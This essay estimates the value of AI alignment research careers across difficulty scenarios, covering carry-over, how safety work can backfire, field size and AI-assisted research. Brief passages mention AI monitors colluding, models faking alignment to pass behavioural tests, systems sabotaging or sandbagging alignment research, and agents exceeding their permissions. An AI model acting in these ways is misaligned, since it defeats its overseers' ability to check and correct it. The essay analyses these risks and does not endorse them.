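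The agendas in the table can't be sorted cleanly by scenario, because one agenda can help in several. Improving current methods is the best of the three agendas in the easy scenario, but it does four times as much good in the intermediate scenario, which accounts for 12 of its 17 microdooms. If we label each agenda by the scenario that supplies most of its value, two belong to the intermediate scenario, one to the hard scenario and none to the easy one. A funder who wanted half the field to work on the easy scenario, to match a credence of 0.5, would then have no agenda to fund for that half. It makes more sense to compare agendas by their totals, which already include the credences.

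*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) has a similar table, with alignment techniques in the rows and general failure modes in the columns. One column covers techniques that work only up to some level of AI capability, or that fail if capability jumps suddenly. Such a limit could explain why current methods score zero in the hard scenario. Another column covers collusion, in which AI systems that should be monitoring each other cooperate to undermine the monitoring. The paper focuses most on failures that many techniques share, because several layers of protection could then fail together. The totals of 17 and 22.5 don't reflect a similar risk. If everyone in the field worked on the two highest-scoring agendas, the field would have little to fall back on if alignment turned out to be hard.

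### Does work on hard cases carry over to easier ones?

One argument for working on the hard scenario is that a solution to it would work in all the others. Cryptographers reason this way when they assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. Most messages have no eavesdropper, but a system that is secure under that assumption is also secure under any milder one.

If a finished solution performs acceptably in its worst case, it also performs acceptably on average, because an average can't be lower than the minimum. But even a solution that works in every scenario makes less difference in the easy one, where there is little to fix.

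The logistic curve from earlier helps separate these two things. On that curve, the effects of 5, 60 and 10 microdooms all come from the same amount of progress, so all of the second agenda's progress already carries over, even though its largest effect is twelve times its smallest. Almost none of foundational theory's progress carries over. Its 60 microdooms in the hard scenario represent six times as much progress as the second agenda makes there. If all of that progress carried over to the two easier scenarios, theory's effects would be about 30, 360 and 60 microdooms, and its value would rise from 15 microdooms to 135. Even if only a tenth carried over, theory would be worth about 24 microdooms, more than either of the other agendas.

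So the case for theory depends heavily on carry-over, and there are good reasons to expect less of it than cryptographers get. A pessimistic enough assumption can make a problem impossible. In machine learning, no method predicts well in every conceivable environment, so a researcher who insists on good predictions in the worst one will find no method that works. Some alignment researchers expect most worst-case assumptions to have this effect, and think that methods based on evidence from real models will carry over a long way towards more capable ones. Others reply that a more modest goal, such as a robot that never deliberately kills anyone, might be achievable even in the worst case, though nobody has shown that it is.

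A solution to a hard scenario may also be too burdensome for anyone to use in an easier one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives the example of a rule to build only AI as capable as that of 2010. Such AI couldn't cause a catastrophe, but better AI is so useful that many developers would ignore the rule. *Safety tax* is the paper's term for what developers give up by using a safety method. A slow and expensive method for the hard scenario might work in the easy one but go unused, because developers who thought alignment was easy would see no reason to accept the delay and expense.

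The argument from cryptography is also about complete solutions, while most researchers produce parts of one. Suppose a theorist shows how to write down a goal that would be safe for an AI system to pursue. The result is useless until somebody finds a way to give a trained model that goal, and nobody knows what that method will look like. If it requires goals in another form, somebody will have to redo the theorist's work. An estimate of 60 microdooms in the hard scenario must already allow for this risk. People who improve current methods face less of it because the rest of the system already exists and they can test their part in it. A theorist can reduce the risk by choosing questions that must be answered for many possible solutions to work.

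Even partial carry-over changes how a field should divide its researchers. With 1,000 researchers, the example's credences and equal logarithmic returns, the best division was 500, 300 and 200. If each person working on the intermediate scenario also does half as much for the easy scenario as somebody dedicated to it, the best division becomes 200, 600 and 200, because the middle group now helps in two scenarios. If they do at least 62.5% as much for the easy scenario as a dedicated person, nobody should work on the easy scenario alone, and the best division is 0, 800 and 200.

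### Finding out which scenario is true

Research can be valuable without solving anything if it helps people choose the right agenda. Its value is the expected value of the best choice after seeing the result, minus the expected value of the best choice now.

With the example's credences, a researcher should currently choose methods for harder cases, worth 22.5 microdooms. Suppose a study could reveal the true scenario first. The researcher would then choose current methods if alignment is easy, methods for harder cases if it is intermediate and theory if it is hard. On average, that is worth

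**0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 60 = 35 microdooms**

The study is therefore worth 12.5 microdooms for each researcher who would act on it.

Most of the gain comes from learning whether alignment is hard. A study that showed only whether alignment is hard would be worth 10 microdooms per researcher, while one that showed only whether it is easy would be worth 2.5. If alignment is easy, the best agenda averts only 5 microdooms more than the one the researcher would have chosen without the study.

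No real study would be so reliable. Suppose one correctly identifies the hard scenario 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time in the other two. It would be worth about 6 microdooms for each researcher who chose an agenda by its result. The person who ran it would give up the 22.5 microdooms they could have averted by working on methods for harder cases, so the study would be worthwhile if at least four researchers used it. With hundreds of researchers, the total gain would be much larger, though crowding would reduce the gain from each.

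Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A model that shares its developers' goals and one that only pretends to would both pass a behavioural test. Experiments on today's models might therefore identify the intermediate scenario, by revealing faults that people can study, but fail to distinguish the easy scenario from the hard one.

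Even a study with that limitation would be worth 7.5 microdooms per researcher if people interpreted it correctly. If it found no faults, the researcher's credences would be 5/7 in the easy scenario and 2/7 in the hard one. Theory would then be worth about 17 microdooms and improving current methods about 7. Good test results would therefore favor working on the hardest version of the problem, odd as that seems, because in this example there is little left to do if alignment is easy. If the researcher instead took the results as proof that alignment was easy and switched to improving current methods, the study would be worth only 0.5 microdooms.

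Some people argue for studying the difficulty of alignment directly. One proposal measures it as the time humanity would take to build human-level AI if it waited until it was more than 95% confident that the AI was safe, divided by the time it will take on the present course. People who consider alignment trivial would put this ratio at about 1. By the proposal's rough estimate, the leading AI companies' views in 2023 corresponded to a ratio of 1.1 to 1.5, while many pessimists seemed to think it could well be 2 or more.

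The main argument for such work is that showing that a problem is hard may be much easier than solving it. Researchers could turn each camp's intuitions into predictions about current systems, or build small models that develop the faults pessimists expect. Convincing evidence that alignment is very hard might also persuade governments to stop the most dangerous projects, a benefit not included in the estimate of 12.5 microdooms.

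Researchers could use fewer resources by solving the easy parts of alignment first, moving on to harder ones and judging how difficult alignment is from their rate of progress. That works only if they can tell whether they have solved the easy parts, and if the rest doesn't depend on a single missing idea. Researchers who teach a chatbot to be polite may learn very little about how a far more capable system would behave in situations unlike its training.

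### How safety work can do harm

Alignment research could also do harm, a possibility that the effects discussed so far leave out. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training can do so, citing a result on account deletion in which a model trained to resist attacks was less safe than the model it was built from. The paper criticises tests that record only whether an AI agent refuses or complies, because they ignore whether the agent stays within the authority people gave it and confuse doing the task with resisting manipulation. A developer relying on such a test could see the safety score rise while the agent became more dangerous.

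That evidence concerns agents that exceed their permissions, which is far less serious than an existential catastrophe. But false reassurance could have a similar effect on a larger scale. In the hard scenario, part of the small chance of success comes from the possibility that developers realise they have no adequate method and stop. If a convincing but mistaken result lowered the chance of success from 4% to 3.997%, it would do 30 microdooms of harm.

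Alignment work can also speed up AI development. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred, of the University of Oslo, point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has arguably been crucial to making AI systems reliable enough to succeed commercially. Getting useful AI earlier is a benefit if alignment is easy, but it leaves researchers less time to find a solution if alignment is harder. In the earlier threshold example, a 20-year career was worth 290 microdooms because it brought a solution forward by about a week, so if the same career also brought the deadline forward by a week, the benefit would be cancelled.

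Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, bases an argument on this loss of time in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). A problem is *legible* if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while it is unsolved. An *illegible* problem is obscure or falls in a common blind spot, so they may well allow the release without a solution. Solving a legible problem removes an obstacle to release, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on legible problems has low or even negative expected value, and that making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it. Dai's list of examples, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes the need for AI systems to be good at philosophy, because they might otherwise help humanity make catastrophic philosophical errors.

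If Dai is right, work on an illegible problem is helpful at first but can become harmful. Once leaders recognise the problem, solving it may only bring forward the release of a system with other problems that they still don't see.

The argument depends on leaders waiting for solutions, which several commenters doubt they do. One notes that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. If developers will release their systems regardless, solving a legible problem doesn't bring the release forward. But even a small chance that they are waiting matters. If the chance is 5%, bringing the release forward by 20 weeks would cancel out the benefit of a career worth 290 microdooms. That is a long time for one person's work to save, though a method as important as RLHF, which more than one person developed, could save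 that much.

Dai also reports a counterargument from Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF. Solving some illegible problems may require solving legible ones first, so that aligning current models would build the knowledge and skills for aligning much more capable ones. If enough carried over, the work would be worth the lost time. Dai questions how much illegible problems depend on legible ones, and would ask Christiano whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer to work on.

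Großmann worries about another kind of delay, in which waiting for a solution to alignment that may never come could hold up measures that society already needs. Theory would have a negative effect of its own if governments treated a promising research programme as a reason not to act.

### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that safety work in general may do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would take her higher without preventing the fall, so a responsible bystander would refuse and let her break a few bones now. The argument about AI has four premises:

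- A safety failure will certainly happen.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety work increases the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous instruments. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle in which anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

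The most obvious candidate is the premise that failure is certain. A reader who saw the paper's abstract on a forum asked whether Cappelen and colleagues were assuming their conclusion. They defend the premise at length, arguing that every safety system depends on fallible people and equipment, that preventing harm takes precision that causing it doesn't, and that even if AI improved safety as fast as it increased danger, danger would sometimes be ahead for a while. These points make it plausible that a disaster will happen eventually, but a disaster that kills 10,000 people isn't an existential catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe at 98% in the easy scenario has no reason to treat humanity there as a doomed climber, though the analogy fits the hard scenario much better.

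Counting only existential catastrophes also narrows the second premise, because delaying a failure then does harm only if it turns a survivable failure into an unsurvivable one. Cappelen and colleagues accept something close to this in a footnote, where they write that if damage has a maximum, the argument applies only up to a height that might be fatal. The early failure must also have a lasting effect, since a small fall doesn't save the climber if she gets up and starts again.

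Cappelen and colleagues discuss a version of this objection. A terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town and then a city, and somebody can save only the village. Saving it is clearly the right thing to do, even though the first successful attack then hits the larger town. They agree, if the later attacks are certain and independent of the first. But they reply that later AI disasters aren't certain, and that an early one might lead people to take more care. Their argument is therefore strongest if small disasters work as warnings.

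Another forum reader objected that a halt to AI development is the main safety measure that people such as Yudkowsky argue for. A halt would keep the climber on the ground, so the objection to chalk doesn't apply to it.

### Whether small failures would serve as warnings

*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might prevent extremely powerful AI, humanity might ban it, its goals might be harmless, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that wanted to destroy them. These possibilities call for different work. If survival depends on detecting dangerous systems, people should try very hard to prevent accidents, whereas if it depends on a ban, they should use accidents to win support for one. Preventing small accidents might therefore make a ban less likely. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne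 also doubt that safe AI would stay safe for long, because developers tend to respond to a safe system by building a more powerful one.

In a published reply, Sterri and Skjelbred see several obstacles to using accidents this way. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, and a near-existential one might come too late. The most dangerous systems might give no warning, behaving well until they were powerful enough to take over. They also doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that might never happen or might prove unnecessary. They would rather rely on public anger over jobs lost to automation.

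Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne respond that their proposal does not involve causing or allowing accidents. They want people to put more effort into turning an accident into effective policy once it has happened. This answers much of the moral objection, since it can be worthwhile both to prevent accidents and to prepare to make use of those that happen. An agenda that prevents small accidents does net harm only if the lost warnings matter more than what the work teaches people about preventing large accidents. The Pentagon's contract is slight evidence that people ignore minor warnings, though an offensive chatbot is a much weaker warning than an accident that kills people.

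### What one negative effect does to a total

Such harms matter more when the scenario in which they occur is more likely. Suppose improving current methods still averts 10 microdooms in the easy scenario and 40 in the intermediate one, but does harm in the hard scenario because it hides faults that would have alarmed people. The table compares the example's credences with those of the earlier pessimist, who assigns 0.02 to the easy scenario, 0.08 to the intermediate one and 0.90 to the hard one.

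| Effect in the hard scenario, in microdooms | Value with the example's credences | Value for the pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 3.4 |
| −10 | 15 | −5.6 |
| −30 | 11 | −23.6 |
| −85 | 0 | −73.1 |

With the example's credences, a harm of 30 microdooms puts the agenda behind theory but leaves it well worth doing. With the pessimist's credences, the same work does more harm than good once that effect falls below about −4 microdooms. The pessimist and someone with the example's credences could therefore agree on every effect and still disagree about whether anyone should do the work. Dai suspects that people in AI safety already disagree in this way, with some sensing that work on highly legible problems does harm and others continuing to value it.

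A harm that all agendas share equally doesn't affect the choice of agenda, but it does weaken the case for hiring the researcher at all. Suppose the existence of a busy alignment field reassures governments, so that each additional researcher does 30 microdooms of harm in the hard scenario whatever they work on. With the example's credences, the three totals fall from 17, 22.5 and 15 to 11, 16.5 and 9, and their order stays the same. For the pessimist, all the totals fall by 27 microdooms. Work on current methods and work on methods for harder cases both become harmful on balance, but theory is still worth 27.8 microdooms, down from 54.8.

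## What one more researcher adds to an existing field

The effects of 5, 60 and 10 microdooms in the example are invented. People estimating a real researcher's effect rarely start from scenarios. They guess how much the whole field reduces the risk, then work out one person's share. But the expected value calculation should use the effect of the next person to join the field, and the average member's effect can be several times larger than that.

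### The average researcher and the next one

The average contribution of a field's researchers is easily confused with what one more researcher would add. A spreadsheet posted for people considering careers in AI safety assumed that, in the cases where safety work might matter, the field had a 10% chance of averting disaster. It then divided that chance by the number of people likely to be in the field. A commenter pointed out that this gives an average. If 500 people would have well over half the chance that 1,000 people have, the second 500 add less than the first, and the next person to join adds less than the average.

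The author accepted the point and added a correction, which asks how much of its effect the field would keep at half its size. The correction implies the saturating curve from the submarine search, 1 − e^(−N/s) for a field of N people. If half the field would achieve a share h of what the whole field achieves, then

**N/s = 2 × ln(h / (1 − h))**

**marginal effect ÷ average effect = (N/s) / (e^(N/s) − 1)**

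The commenter preferred logarithmic returns, for which the ratio is (1 − h)/ln 2. The table applies both curves to a field of 1,000 people who together reduce the risk by 10 percentage points, an average of 100 microdooms each.

| Share of the effect that half the field would achieve | Next person, saturating curve, in microdooms | Next person, logarithmic curve, in microdooms |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65 | 58 |
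| 70% | 38 | 43 |
| 80% | 18 | 29 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 14 |

The commenter expected a fairly mild correction to the average. If each doubling of the field removed 5 to 10% of a 50% risk, the next person in a field of 1,000 would avert 36 to 72 microdooms. But if half the field would do 90% as well as the whole, the next researcher would contribute only one-eighteenth to one-seventh of the average.

Another commenter doubted that any smooth curve could describe research talent. Someone might think one exceptional researcher is worth a hundred others but still couldn't solve alignment alone, while an organisation full of such people could. On a logarithmic curve, a hundredfold increase is only about seven doublings, which would add little if the first researcher had almost no chance. This is the critical mass problem again, where the next person can be worth more than the average until the field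 reaches that mass. Asking about halving the field is still useful, because people have some intuition about it and it exposes the assumption about the curve.

### Three models from 2023

In 2023 a forum post valued one more AI safety career with three models, which its author called extremely naive. The first is logarithmic:

**reduction in risk = 0.2 × ln N / ln 100,000**

Here N is the number of people in the field, and 100,000 is an assumed ideal size at which the field would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. The slope is 0.2/(N × 11.5), where 11.5 is the natural log of 100,000, so with 350 people the next one averts just under 50 microdooms. The threshold model gave the same 1/z rule, with person-years in place of people.

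The second model, which allows for differences between people, assumes that 350 people already reduce the risk by 10 percentage points and that the best tenth of them account for 90% of the reduction. The top 35 people therefore contribute 9 points, an average of about 2,600 microdooms each, and the other 315 contribute 1 point, an average of about 32 each. The median contribution in the model is 31 microdooms. The mean is 286, which is higher than the contribution of someone at the 90th percentile (269).

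That mean of 286 microdooms is an average effect, calculated by dividing 10 percentage points by 350 people. The logarithmic model also implies that 350 people achieve about 10 points in total, or 291 microdooms each, so the two models agree almost exactly on what the field achieves. The figure of 50 is lower because it is the effect of the next person rather than the average effect per person.

In the third model, which is linear, growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, or about 10 microdooms per newcomer. In the logarithmic model, the same growth would cut the risk by only 6 points, but the first newcomer would cut it five times as much as in the linear model, because most of the gain comes from people who join early.

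The next table changes one assumption at a time. "Target size" means the 100,000 people in the logarithmic model and the 10,000 in the linear one.

| Assumption changed | Logarithmic | Skewed, mean | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 286 | 10 |
| Risk reduction halved | 25 | 143 | 5 |
| Target size ten times as large | 41 | 286 | 1 |
| 1,100 people already in the field | 16 | 91 | 11 |

Every answer is proportional to the assumed risk reduction, which is the least well-supported number. Beyond that, the logarithmic answer depends mostly on the current headcount, and the linear answer depends mostly on the target. The skewed mean doesn't depend on the target, as a reader of the post noticed. Its last entry is also misleading because it assumes that 1,100 people achieve no more than 350 did.

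None of the three models separates difficulty scenarios. Each starts with a reduction in overall risk, which already depends on somebody's credences in those scenarios, so the models can't show how a newcomer's value changes when the credences do. If the 16 microdooms in the last row come entirely from an intermediate scenario with a credence of 0.3, the effect is 53 microdooms in that scenario and zero elsewhere. Someone who then lowers that credence to 0.1 should value the newcomer at about 5 microdooms. If the effect is 16 microdooms in every scenario, the same change in credence makes no difference. Without separate scenarios, the models also can't help anyone choose an agenda.

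### A larger field

The figure of 350 people is out of date. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 full-time equivalents on technical work and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. With 1,100 people in the field, the next one is worth 16 microdooms under the logarithmic model. Counting only the 600 technical people gives 29, which is the better figure for someone who thinks that more policy workers don't lower the value of another technical researcher.

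Both headcounts are probably too low. The count relies on team pages, LinkedIn and published research, plus an intuitive guess at the end, and it lists only 40 technical people at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI. One commenter noticed that the estimates for past years keep rising as the author finds people who were already in the field, and inferred that the true number might be 50 to 100% higher. The next person would then be worth 8 to 11 microdooms. The old figure of 50 would also have been too high at the time, so part of the drop since 2023 would come from better counting.

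Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the business intelligence firm Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, 119 of them at Anthropic. Glass.ai defined safety broadly, to include security and chatbots' effects on mental health. Even so, three of the companies said the figures were too low, but declined to give their own.

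The field will also keep growing during a newcomer's career. The number of technical people has grown by about 21% a year. If the whole field of 1,100 grew at that rate for ten years, it would average about 3,300 people, and a newcomer who worked all ten years would avert about 5 microdooms instead of 16. If advanced AI arrived in three years, the field would average about 1,480 people and the newcomer would avert 12.

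### Who joins, and who would have joined instead

The estimate of 16 microdooms applies to an average newcomer whose arrival makes the field one person larger. Few newcomers fit that description, and the estimate needs large corrections for the rest.

Someone who takes an existing job adds only the difference between their work and what the next-best applicant would have done. If that applicant would have done 80% as much, the hire is worth 3 microdooms. But the applicant may take another safety job and displace someone else, who may do the same. The fair comparison is with the person at the end of that chain, who may be much weaker than the runner-up.

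The spreadsheet's author thought replacement mattered less in alignment than in most fields because alignment had so much room to grow. That is now doubtful for junior people. MATS Research, which runs a training programme for the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that organisations with money to spend still couldn't take on many juniors, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few before quality suffers. Fellowships were on course to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, three to four times the number of technical people in the 2025 count. One more junior applicant therefore mostly displaces another.

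Researchers also differ in how much risk they avert. If the skewed model is right about the spread, and we scale it so that the mean newcomer averts 16 microdooms, the median researcher averts 1.7 and one at the 90th percentile averts 15. Someone with no idea where they would fall should use the mean, as the spreadsheet's author argues, but most people have some idea. One commenter suggests that a record of published research and a place on a top doctoral programme are good reasons to expect more than the average, and a person with neither should presumably expect less.

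These two corrections interact. In the skewed model, a researcher at the 90th percentile who gets a job ahead of one at the 80th adds 9 microdooms, while one at the 50th who gets a job ahead of one at the 40th adds 0.4. Both figures assume that the employer can tell the applicants apart. If it can't, the person who gets the job is no better on average than the one who doesn't, and the expected gain is zero. According to MATS Research, employers put most weight on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation, which suggests that they can't easily tell applicants apart on paper.

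Mentoring can greatly increase a researcher's expected value. Suppose a senior researcher worth 16 microdooms gives up 4 of them by spending a quarter of their time supervising three people who couldn't otherwise have entered the field. If the three each contribute the mean amount for newcomers, they add 47 microdooms in total. If they each contribute the median amount, they add only 5, barely more than the senior researcher gave up. The gain therefore depends on finding the few people who will produce most of the value, and it disappears if those people would have found another mentor.

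Finally, the value of what the researcher would have done instead has to be subtracted. Somebody who leaves a safety job worth 12 microdooms for one worth 16 adds 4. Somebody who would otherwise have sped up the development of dangerous systems adds more than 16, because that work would have been harmful. Alternatives that don't affect existential risk subtract very little, because one microdoom is worth about 8,000 lives in expectation, counting only the 8 billion people alive today. The best health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so it would take a $40 million donation to match one microdoom. Such a large difference is also a reason to doubt the 16, since the charities' figure is based on randomised trials and the 16 on a guess that 100,000 people would reduce the risk by 20 percentage points.

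### Capacity instead of research

Some people in the field now think that one more technical researcher is unlikely to make much difference and that building capacity matters more. This view has two versions, which are hard to reconcile.

A person could also contribute by expanding the field's own capacity. MATS Research suggests that training people to set new research agendas may be worth more than training them to work on existing ones, even though employers currently prefer people who do the second. Senior operations staff are also scarce, and a good head of operations might let an organisation hire several more researchers. Three additional hires of average quality would be worth 47 microdooms, three times as much as joining as an average researcher. But this value depends on what each additional researcher is worth, so if that is almost nothing, making room for three more isn't worth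 much either.

In the other version, most of the good comes from improving society's capacity to deal with the problem, either by helping people understand the risk or by building tools that help companies and governments coordinate. This version holds even if additional technical work is nearly useless. In the earlier threshold example, raising the chance that developers use a sufficient method by one percentage point averted about 3,300 microdooms. If about 200 people working on law and public understanding could achieve that together, they would do as much good as 200 researchers who each avert 16 microdooms. Whether they could achieve it is as much a guess as anything in the technical estimates, and the figure per person is an average, like the spreadsheet's first figure.

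### AI systems as part of the field

When people did all of the field's work, the number of researchers was a reasonably good measure of how much work got done. AI systems now do part of the work, so the value of another researcher depends partly on how the AI systems' output changes when that person joins.

Call the proportional response β: if the number of people rises by 1%, the total useful work rises by β%. One person joining H others is an increase of 1/H, which raises the total by β/H. On the logarithmic curve, then,

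**Δ = k × β / H**

where k is 0.2/ln 100,000, or 0.0174. Without AI, β is 1. The table keeps the field at 1,100 people and supposes that AI systems do five times as much useful work as the people do.

| How the AI systems' work depends on people | β | Next person, in microdooms |
|---|---|---|
| Each person directs a share of it, and a newcomer brings more | 1 | 16 |
| Half of any increase in people carries through to the total | 0.5 | 8 |
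| It goes on regardless of how many people there are | 0.17 | 2.6 |

AI does not raise the value in the first row because crowding cancels out the newcomer's extra output, as in the earlier threshold example. With logarithmic returns, the ability to direct a team of agents makes a researcher more valuable only if they direct agents better than the rest of the field does.

An additional researcher can be worth more if they have a scarce skill that limits the field's progress. Suppose the amount of useful work is limited by how much people can check, and only 200 of the 1,100 researchers can check it well. The next researcher with that skill then joins a field of 200 and averts 87 microdooms, while the next one without it averts almost none.

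Most of the recent evidence fits the first row or this last case better than the third. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after 11 weeks with the company's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible, and attributed around 80% of the current speed-up to AI use. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that people remain in control of the research and mostly use the models as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous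 contributions would soon matter more.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) adds that agents still struggle with research judgement, and that work that looks complete often contains mistakes people have to find and correct.

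How much work agents do is a poor guide to how much they add. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's agents went from running half a workday per researcher each day to running 5.7 workdays, counting eight hours of continuous running as a workday. The company also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of the team's headcount. If that is right, 60 people with agents are about as useful as 100 without, and the agents raise output by about two thirds. That is far less than 5.7 extra workdays would suggest, and even further below the twelvefold gains that some Anthropic staff reported in informal polls. METR gave those polls very little weight, partly because one person's gain is not the same as the whole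 company's.

There is less evidence about safety research in particular. According to iXBT, safety researchers at OpenAI credited people with all the main ideas in their area behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while some of their colleagues in pre-training had developed ideas together with an agent. Documented human workweeks on safety and alignment at OpenAI also rose by 77% between January and September, through hiring and through existing researchers changing fields. This crowding lowers the value of the next researcher whatever the agents do.

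The evidence for the third row is mostly about trends. In a METR experiment from July, AI agents and people tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People spent about $2,500 for each 1% of improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the agents were cheaper only up to budgets of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. But agents have improved since then, and a METR report from November is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Managers interviewed by MATS Research expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. They found that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools, because juniors tend to accept bad code that somebody later has to rewrite. For someone starting a long career, β may be close to 1 now but much lower for most of that career.

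Faster AI development also leaves a new researcher less time to contribute before the deadline. If past alignment work totals 10,000 person-years, the middle estimate, and the field stays at 1,100 people, someone who works for ten years before the deadline adds 10 person-years to a total of 21,000. If the deadline comes in five years, they add 5 to a total of 15,500, and their effect falls by about a third. AI would also have to speed up alignment research to make up for that loss.

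In an essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith identifies the central problem as a shortage of time. If AI labour speeds up the development of more capable systems while their safety still depends on slow and scarce humans, the humans probably won't have enough time to make them safe. Carlsmith proposes a halfway point, which is to build an AI system that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building this system should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence, and it could then do much of the remaining work.

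The main obstacle Carlsmith discusses is evaluating research. Much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a fairly good record of judging. Conceptual research is harder to judge because often the only test is for people to think about it, and human researchers already disagree about which work is good. Carlsmith therefore wants to automate the experimental part first and use it to improve methods for checking the rest. People who build those methods could be worth far more than the average newcomer. In the logarithmic model, doubling the field's useful work averts about 12,000 microdooms, so if 100 people made that doubling possible, they would avert an average of 120 microdooms each.

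Human checking doesn't have to slow the research, though. Carlsmith points out that AI systems could keep working while people review the results and step in only when they find a problem. β could then be low even if people still contribute to safety.

The amount of checking the work needs probably depends on the difficulty scenario. If alignment is easy, AI systems are likely to do alignment research honestly, and people can hand over a lot of it to them. If it is hard, the systems may sabotage the research or hold back their best work, so progress is limited by what people can verify. Suppose β is 0.2 in the easy scenario, 0.5 in the intermediate one and 1 in the hard one. Multiplying the invented effects of 5, 60 and 10 microdooms by these values gives 1, 30 and 10, and the researcher's value falls from 22.5 microdooms to 11.5. The hard scenario's share of that value roughly doubles, from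 9% to 17%. It could rise further if AI labour made success possible in cases where people working alone had almost no chance, which Carlsmith thinks may be true of alignment.

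## How much the answer changes when the guessed effects change

Each scenario contributes p_i × Δ_i to the value of a researcher, so doubling either the credence or the effect doubles the contribution. But an error in the effects can change the total more than an error in the credences, because the credences must add to 1 and the effects have no similar limit.

### What each input can do to the total

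Because the credences add to 1, the total is a weighted average of the effects. With effects of 5, 60 and 10 microdooms, a researcher is worth between 5 and 60 microdooms whatever credences a person holds. Raising one credence means lowering the others. If the credence in the hard scenario doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 and the other two shrink in proportion, the hard scenario's contribution doubles, but the total falls from 22.5 to 19.4 microdooms.

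People's estimates of the effects can differ by much larger factors. In the simple models from 2023, one more career was worth from 10 to 286 microdooms. In the hard scenario, replacing a 4% chance of success with a 0.1% chance cut the effect by a factor of 40.

Tractability can vary only within limits. In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Kwa starts from a problem where doubling the resources adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. One doubling would solve a problem ten times as tractable, and few such problems remain unsolved. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to gain the same 10 points, and Kwa thinks most problems that have a solution are easier than that. A 100-fold range is still wide, and the marginal effect also depends on how many people already work on the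 scenario.

The table shows how the total of 22.5 microdooms changes when one effect is wrong by a factor of ten and the credences stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Effect changed | Total if the true effect is a tenth as large | Total if it is ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (5 microdooms) | 20.3 | 45 |
| Intermediate (60) | 6.3 | 184.5 |
| Hard (10) | 20.7 | 40.5 |

Overestimating the effect in a scenario matters only if that scenario contributes a lot to the total. Setting the effects in the easy and hard scenarios to zero, for example, would still leave 18 microdooms. An underestimate can matter in any scenario, so someone checking their figures should ask whether a small estimate is far too low, as well as whether the largest is too high.

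Researchers seem to spend their effort on the probabilities rather than the effects. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, a 2026 post about when advanced AI will arrive, observes that the likelihood of each date has had far more attention than how much impact people could have if that date were correct. A commenter suggests a table with concrete projects in the rows, arrival dates in the columns and a rough high, medium or low in each cell. For difficulty scenarios, the table of agendas already has this form, and most of the uncertainty is in its cells.

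### Break-even points

A break-even point is the value of an uncertain number at which the decision changes. Once we know it, we can decide by judging which side of it the number is probably on, without knowing the number exactly.

In the invented agenda table, methods for harder cases are worth 22.5 microdooms, improving current methods 17 and foundational theory 15. Theory averts 10 microdooms in the intermediate scenario and 60 in the hard one, so it takes the lead if

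**0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × (effect in the hard scenario) > 22.5**

which means an effect above 97.5 microdooms instead of 60. The next table gives other changes that would displace the leader, one at a time.

| Number changed | Present value | Break-even value | New leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory's effect if alignment is hard | 60 | 97.5 | Theory |
| Current methods' effect if alignment is easy | 10 | 21 | Current methods |
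| Current methods' effect if alignment is intermediate | 40 | 58 | Current methods |
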